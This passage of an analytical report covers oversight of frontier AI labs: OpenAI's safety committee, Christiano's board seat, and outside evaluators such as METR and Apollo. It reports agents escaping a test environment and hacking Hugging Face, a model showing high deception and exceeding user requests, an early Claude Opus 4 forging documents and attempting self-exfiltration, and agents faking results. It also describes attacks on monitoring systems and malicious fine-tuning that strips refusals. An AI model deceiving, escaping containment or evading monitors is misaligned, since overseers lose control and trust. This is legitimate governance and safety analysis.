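"Request" is a weaker word than the memorandum's "require", though he may have been speaking loosely. His silence doesn't show whether the committee has ever intervened, because a committee would give the same answer whether it had done so ten times or never. Confidentiality has some justification, since company staff may speak more freely to a committee that keeps their doubts private, and explaining why it stopped a model could tell attackers what the model can do. Even a reliable count of halted releases would not measure the committee's influence, because engineers who expect it to refuse a model may fix the problem before they submit it.

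Kolter described a broad remit for the committee, including AI agents that might leak data after reading malicious text online, the theft of model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves), and AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. He also included chatbots' effects on mental health, so the committee could review a product like adult mode, though it is not known whether it did.

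The Associated Press also spoke to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a signatory of the Not For Private Gain statement. OpenAI had served a subpoena on him at home while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, so he had little reason to flatter the company. He thought Kolter was a good choice and was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Not For Private Gain made the case for staff more strongly. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and Kolter also runs a university department. Without staff, they can make much less use of their right to examine everything.

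### Two release decisions in September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released one powerful model after a delay and shelved another. Both decisions fell squarely within the committee's powers.

The first model was GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI also voluntarily informed the White House when it slowed the model's development in August. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two days before the release, based the case for the model's safety on its refusals, monitoring and clean record in the trap tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had gone after the forbidden targets in 56% of those tests.

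OpenAI does not mention the Safety and Security Committee in that account. It uses "we" throughout, including for the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, which the leadership made after advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but did not say who approved the restart. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have had a part in that decision too.

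In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. If so, the committee did not stop Astra. It may have demanded the delay, asked for one more safeguard, approved the model as it stood or let it pass without a vote. The delay doesn't indicate which, because the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's framework were enough to explain it.

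The second model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had scrapped the launch, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company still plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on these faults.

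Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also credits OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The decision therefore put business at risk, which makes it better evidence of caution than a delay that nobody notices. Jackson nevertheless objects to a private company making it. He wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release, because a competitor under the same pressure might choose differently. A strong board committee would answer part of this objection, since its members may not consider the company's profits. But it would not bind Google or Meta, and it would still be part of the organisation whose model it was judging.

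OpenAI's account of Astra, Axios' report of the August slowdown and the articles by Ray and Jackson do not record the committee's part in either decision. OpenAI came closest to describing the committee's role in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which confirms that the company held GPT-6.1 Astra back and explains that the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about safeguards, with oversight from the committee. This describes the process in general, and "may" leaves open whether the group reviewed, or the committee oversaw, decisions about a particular model.

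Both cases therefore belong in the grade where no judgement is possible, because the committee may have been decisive in one, both or neither. Without much risk, OpenAI could publish the date on which the committee reviewed a model and whether the committee asked for changes. Outsiders would learn a good deal about the committee without learning how to misuse the model.

### The attack that no release decision could have stopped

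In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was the most serious known failure of OpenAI's safeguards that year. The committee's power to halt a launch was no help, because OpenAI was testing the models, not launching them. The committee could have used its broader authority over safety practices to ask beforehand for better isolation or closer monitoring, but it is not publicly known whether it did. Kolter had not commented publicly on the year's security incidents by September, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view, according to Сизов.

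California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It cites OpenAI's own claim that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

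Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Associated Press reports both positions in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

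The case shows that the attorney general is willing to go to court over OpenAI's safety. However, the statutes on the complaint's first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and a state can use such laws against a company that has no nonprofit, committee or memorandum. The defendants include the Foundation, whose committee is supposed to supervise the company's safety practices. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. If that is true, Bonta would also struggle to enforce the memorandum's terms about the committee, because he needs information from the company to do so.

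### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining both boards.

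Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later went to work for the US government's AI institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI when he joined OpenAI's board.

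Christiano (2026) explained his decision the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these subjective beliefs, meant to convey roughly how large he thinks the problem is.

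His argument has two parts, and the first concerns speed. OpenAI has predicted that AI may be able to take over AI research completely within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, each improvement in the algorithms would produce more and better automated researchers, which could improve the algorithms again. This loop could slow down if new ideas get harder to find or the automated researchers run short of computing power. If neither slows it enough, he expects six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

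The second part concerns the goals that models learn. Companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward. An agent trained this way might learn to evade human control and hide the evidence because doing so earns more reward. Researchers have long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano thinks recent incidents make it more than a theory. Faster progress would make both problems worse, since people would have less time to correct flaws in systems that could do more damage.

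He thinks governments will eventually have to coordinate, at home and internationally. Until then, in his view, a developer can strengthen its safeguards, slow down where necessary and publish evidence about its risks, and he joined hoping to help OpenAI do so. He described the appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He wrote that the world should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

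The committee Christiano joined does poorly by that test. Outsiders can verify that OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another, but not that the committee influenced either decision. If he persuaded the committee to publish more about its reviews, that would be an early and easily visible sign of his influence. His appointment suggests that OpenAI did not want a compliant committee, since he says publicly that the company is not on track. But he also says he is encouraged by how seriously its leaders take these risks, and having a well-known critic on the board helps OpenAI's reputation whether or not it listens to him.

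### A company board seat and a government post

Christiano now advises CAISI, the government institute that tests frontier models, while helping to supervise OpenAI, which builds them. The Foundation states in a one-sentence footnote to its announcement that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The footnote describes limits on his work for CAISI but none on his work for the committee.

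The arrangement is defensible, partly because the committee needs someone who can notice which test is missing from a company's report, and few people have evaluated frontier models for dangerous capabilities on a government's behalf. The recusal is also broader than it had to be, since it covers all evaluations and not only those of OpenAI's models. Under a narrower recusal, he could still have helped to test Anthropic's or Google's models, and a harsh verdict on either would have looked suspicious. He now can't favour OpenAI in that way or see its competitors' secrets in future tests.

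However, the institute loses his help in what is probably his strongest area. It is also unclear exactly what the recusal covers. If CAISI drafted general guidance on how companies should isolate AI agents during tests, that might not count as an OpenAI matter, because the guidance would not be an evaluation and would apply to every lab. It could still cost OpenAI a great deal of money, or save it some. Recusal also does not address what Christiano already knows. If he learned about competitors' unreleased models in earlier government work, he must keep that confidential, but those competitors have to trust that he will, and some might share less with CAISI as a result.

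The Foundation does not explain who checks that he keeps to the terms, or what he should do if CAISI reports a serious problem with an OpenAI model and the committee has to decide how to respond. In one post, he would then be judging the work of his colleagues in the other. The best reason to let him take part is that he would understand the report better than anyone else on the committee.

On balance, there is a stronger case for his committee seat than for keeping both posts. The committee benefits from his knowledge of government testing whether or not he still works in government. CAISI benefits only from his work on matters other than evaluations and OpenAI, which may not be much. If he resigned from the government post, most of these doubts would disappear and fairly little would be lost.

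### Directors who serve on both boards

The Foundation controls the company mainly by appointing and removing its directors. In October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. Not For Private Gain calls this a serious weakness. Each shared director owes duties to both a charity and a business, and must remember at every decision which one they are serving. If most of them put the business first, the charity's power to replace the company's directors would be of very little use, because they would have to replace themselves.

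The overlap extends to the committee, three of whose four members sat on the company's board at the time of the Associated Press interview. If the company ignored a refusal, the Foundation would have to enforce its contract against a business that nearly all of its directors also run.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth. It held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, worth around $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this deadline rewards speed where the public would benefit from caution.

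OpenAI replies in *Our structure* that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings hear about a product early, when it is still easy to change. OpenAI's well-being council, by contrast, first heard about adult mode months after Altman had announced it. Two boards with no shared members might also spend their time fighting each other. On safety questions, the shared directors face less of a legal conflict than it first appears, because on both boards they may consider only the mission. They must also attend yearly training on their duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

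But Kolter's position weakens this reply, because he attends the company's meetings and receives its information as an observer rather than a director. Others could do the same, so early information is not a reason for nearly everyone to sit on both boards. The legal duty governs what directors must consider, but nobody can easily check what they did consider when a delay would have hurt the company.

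The overlap has decreased only slightly. By July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had appointed two more people, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Christiano serves only on the Foundation's board, which appears to satisfy the Delaware commitment that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. California's wording is stricter, requiring at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board within the same period. If "current" means someone who was a director when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the longer-serving directors should have left the company's board by late October 2026. OpenAI's description of a director who would "transition" to the Foundation's board fits this reading. If "current" means anyone in office at the deadline, Christiano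 is enough. The Foundation did not address the question when it announced his appointment.

If the other members have stayed, he and Kolter are two of the five people on the committee, and company directors are still the majority.

Shareholders can also dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation could make this difficult with its 2025 stake of 26%. If all shareholders voted and the Foundation opposed a dismissal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other 74% would have to support it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Shareholders cannot remove Kolter or Christiano this way because neither is a director of the company, which is another advantage of keeping the committee's members off its board.

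### The limits of formal power

OpenAI's board used a much greater power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss him. The board had the legal authority to do so, but most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Toner lost her seat. O'Brien notes that the dispute also made more people aware of the concern that OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

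A committee that delays a model asks far less of a company than a board that removes its chief executive, and employees are unlikely to resign over a few extra weeks of testing. The committee also has a written agreement that an attorney general can take to court, which the board lacked in 2023. A long delay would be harder to sustain, particularly for a flagship product while competitors were releasing theirs. The committee has the authority to insist on one, but it would depend on staff to supply honest test results and carry out a decision that might reduce the value of their own shares, much as the board depended on staff in 2023.

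Anthropic gave outsiders power in another way, through the Long-Term Benefit Trust it set up in 2023. The trustees had no financial stake in the company and could elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Christiano was among the first trustees and stepped down in 2024 when he took his government post. He did not make the same choice at OpenAI two years later. Under the trust's original design, the trustees chose directors but did not approve individual models. If they objected to a launch planned for the following week, their formal remedy was to change the board and hope the new directors acted in time.

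## University and non-profit researchers who test models for the companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the main outside testing groups, began at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. METR and organisations like it measure what a model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to do harm. They see only what a company agrees to show them, unlike OpenAI's safety committee.

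METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. METR did the other three without the developer's involvement, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

Most companies say they want some outside scrutiny. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies, whose policies all include some provision for accountability. But testers cannot tell from a general intention when they will get a model or how long they will have to test it. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, wrote that the group would like to test models before release, but that each lab decides whether to allow this unless the government requires it.

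### From contract to publication

A test of an unreleased model normally starts with a confidentiality agreement. METR also limits what its own staff know. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy of sorting information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies have reason to worry about leaks. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

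The company then decides which version of the model to share. Testing an early version leaves time to correct faults, but the results may not apply to the finished product, while testing a nearly finished version gives more relevant results but leaves hardly any time to act on them. Apollo Research objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers have often worked on the final version shortly before release. A model can do harm long before release, while the company is using it internally. Some of the risk also depends on company procedures that a tester can't check by questioning the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it.

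Testers can sometimes learn a little more by questioning the company. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had an AI system read the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The answers covered things that METR could not learn from the tests alone, but they came from the model's developer.

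METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August. The model came out six days later, so OpenAI had little time to address any unexpected findings or postpone the launch.

Testers also have to leave some questions out of their assessments. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse. It decided not to cover the general risk that a model might sabotage the lab that built it, partly because assessing that risk convincingly might require much closer cooperation with the developer.

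OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it. Lucas Sato, a co-author, later wrote that the cuts were details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on the interim report. He wrote that they did not affect the conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a company to review a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

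### OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that anyone can download and alter. OpenAI warned in the model card that attackers could retrain such models to drop their refusals, and that it could not then add safeguards or withdraw access. The release left OpenAI without the room to correct mistakes that most launches allow.

OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself, training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. It then checked whether the fine-tuned model reached the High level in its Preparedness Framework. Before running the final experiments, OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise the method.

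The reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests on o4-mini, another model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. They then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, that would improve the tests or add new ones, and that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

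METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said in the model card that it had adopted nine, while METR's figures add up to eight. The difference may come from one recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out more of the model's capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Run additional tests | 6 | 2 |
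| Add a safeguard | 1 | 0 |
| Provide other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI did better on the six urgent recommendations, of which METR counted five as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI also told METR why it declined the rest.

Some of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had outperformed experts on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. If a retrained gpt-oss had passed it, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the model was below the High level. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI corrected a fault that had inflated scores, reran all the models, and added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data.

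The retrained models still scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's internal tests, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), and o3 was below the High level. OpenAI went ahead with the release. The review led to an acknowledged change to the tests, but there is no sign that it changed the release. It was still useful, because staying below the threshold on a harder test is a better reason to release a model.

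OpenAI resisted METR's request for clear criteria for the High level. It first described a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had set in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. Without this information, outsiders can't rule out that a company moved its threshold after seeing a model's score.

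METR published its account on 23 October, more than two months after the release, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval. Because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential, it asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft. METR says the edit did not alter its conclusions. But the edit made METR's influence harder to judge, because a comparison of drafts is some of the best evidence of what a reviewer changed.

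### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research in 2025 to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo gave the model invented tasks, usually with instructions to pursue a goal "at any cost", and looked for sabotage and deception.

The early version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

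Anthropic printed this advice in the model's system card and called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". It wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and attributed most of it to the early version being far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the task. Anthropic had not yet addressed that fault when Apollo ran its tests. It also noted that the tests were artificial, with toy company names and no ordinary instructions to be helpful and honest.

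Anthropic then released a later version. Based on its own tests with similar scenarios, it believed that this version behaved roughly like other deployed models in such situations, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on it. Those results would have been the obvious way to check whether the problem was gone, because Apollo had written its tests independently and already had a score for the early version. Anthropic's tests may have been just as good.

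Another part of the card gives some reason for doubt. If Claude Opus 4 believed it had already started copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic regarded this as another form of excessive obedience. The company trained the model against this behaviour only very late, so the problem largely remained in the final version. Anthropic did not consider it an immediate threat, because it trusted its security and models rarely began such an attempt.

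The change had several causes. Anthropic did not release the version Apollo warned about, but it had found the same fault itself and would have had good reason to fix it without Apollo's warning. The effect of the advice about internal use is harder to assess because Anthropic replied only about the released model. The case is still better documented than most, since Anthropic published an outsider's recommendation not to deploy alongside its reasons for releasing a later version.

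### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Companies can also bring in testers after an incident. On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, once so that it could answer their questions about the data and once to give them a fuller set of records after they had pointed out gaps. They spent six days there in all.

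For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The three investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

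OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover, and its own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. It could remove any non-public information from the report, although it had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe their terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. According to METR, OpenAI made no cuts that mattered to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text.

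METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. A contract could not remove this pressure while companies are free to refuse the next inquiry.

The inquiry informed OpenAI's own analysis, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But the security requirements that OpenAI introduced that August cannot be credited to METR and Redwood, because the company also had its own investigation and advice from the security firm CrowdStrike, and the repairs were outside the inquiry's scope.

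In October METR announced that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. These tests are more practical than the earlier exercise because they give a company specific faults to fix, and a second test can show whether it has fixed them.

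METR wants outsiders to have more access after serious incidents, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR proposes that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

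### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not require them to give anyone an employee's access.

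The idea had some precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to internal information and more editorial freedom than in earlier evaluations. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

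Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

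Those terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on and is now developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier, where it has much the same right to publish and the same access as an employee.

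OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The table compares some of them with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and host | Task and time | Access | Publication |
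|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Most of what internal risk teams see; no customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Limited | Needs approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; a team of six looks for covert subversion by models | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
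| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and staff | No public results on internal-only models |

METR's first task at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode called the scope extremely narrow, though he thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

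Apollo accepted an unusual condition that bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or careless remark, but it also makes it harder for Apollo to publish a warning from an employee who has no documents to support it.

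Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators get no access to employees' Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised employee-like access, and asking colleagues why these conversations were happening at all.

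According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry, including Balesni, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, who depend on employees to explain which records matter.

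On this evidence, Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has begun a set of short projects that it may or may not expand. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results inform release decisions. That would bring an outside researcher closer to those decisions than most current work does.

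None of these evaluators is a university. Few academics could leave their teaching for four months to work inside a company, and researchers who need to publish would find some of the terms hard to accept. The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company, but evaluators without shares may still want the company to invite them back.

An Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028, and companies will not be able to drop them at will, as they can the September pledges. Two things to watch are who selects the auditors and how much the auditors can publish, because these questions caused much of the trouble in the voluntary agreements.

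### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Before the embedded team arrived, METR had begun a separate project at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, and by how much. From mid-August to late October 2026, it interviewed staff and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for much of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models may already have crossed. METR also thought the public version of the risk report understated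 the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might therefore interpret it differently, but they cannot see it.

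Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the information was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing it might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

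The second reason has some merit, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help every competitor, including those with weaker safeguards. However, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a strong commercial interest in the same redactions. It could reduce suspicion about its motives by letting a second independent group read the full evidence in confidence and publish whether it agreed with METR.

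McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under its safety policy, and take new steps on safety and security. As of early November, it had promised nothing further. If Anthropic decides it has crossed the threshold and credits METR's review, that would be an acknowledged change with practical consequences.

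### Testing without permission

Researchers can also test a product after its release without asking the company, as any customer could. They avoid redactions and access negotiations but may break the company's terms of service, because testing a model's refusals looks much like trying to misuse it. For example, a researcher checking whether a chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon types roughly what an attacker would. The company may suspend the account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit.

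In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed that companies promise researchers who test their models not to sue them over safety research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). They also criticised the companies' own access programmes, because a company that picks its testers can favour those it expects to be friendly.

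The main difficulty is telling who acts in good faith. If a company exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher from account suspension, many people would soon make that claim falsely. Universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, but this would take time and might exclude people without an institution behind them. A promise not to sue is easier to give, because the company can still block a suspicious account while it investigates.

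A safe harbour would help outside researchers most with products that are already public. It would not give them access to unreleased models or the records of a company's internal agents, so they would still need an invitation to examine those.

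## Academics who take temporary government posts

Outside testers such as METR and Apollo depend on a company's invitation. A government institute can ask to see the same models with the authority of the state, but it needs staff who understand them, and it can borrow some from universities. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, spent nine months on loan to the US AI Safety Institute and later described the work publicly. The Biden administration created the institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute became CAISI in 2025.

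### The legal routes

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a US professor to work for a federal agency without giving up their university job. Part-time advisers, congressional fellows and academics in Britain work with government through other arrangements.

| Route | Who pays | How long | Conflict rules | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act, on loan (a "detail") | The university, which the agency may repay in full, in part or not at all | Up to two years, plus two more | Federal conflict-of-interest laws | Return to the old job or a comparable one |
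| The same Act, by temporary appointment | The agency | The same | The same laws | The same |
| Special government employee | The agency, or nobody | Up to 130 days in any 365 | The main federal conflict law, with looser limits on outside pay | The adviser can keep an outside job throughout |
| Congressional fellowship | Often a foundation or professional society | Usually a year or two | House or Senate rules | Depends on the fellow's previous employer |
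| UK secondment | The university, which the department usually repays | By agreement | Civil service rules on declaring interests | Return to the university |
| UK fixed-term contract | The department | Set by the contract; after four years of renewals the job usually becomes permanent | The same rules | Depends on whether the university granted leave |

OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, requires a professor to have held a career position at the university for at least 90 days. Graduate students who work as research or teaching assistants are not eligible. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, found that all four agencies it examined used details rather than appointments.

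When a professor joins an agency on detail, the university and the agency negotiate who bears the cost. The personnel office advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. But NASA officials told GAO that some universities had no money to contribute. An agency short of money therefore has a reason to favour professors whose universities can afford to lend them for free.

For ethics purposes, the borrowed professor counts as a federal employee. The law forbids them to take part in a specific matter that would directly affect their own finances, their family's or their university's. For example, a professor who owns a large stake in a start-up that tests AI models would have to stay out of the agency's choice of a testing contractor if the start-up or their university applied. But the professor could still design the tests the way their friends in the field prefer, because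 the law covers financial interests and not intellectual ones. Agencies differ in how well they enforce the rules. In 2017 the National Science Foundation's inspector general found that the foundation needed better controls on conflicts of interest among its borrowed staff.

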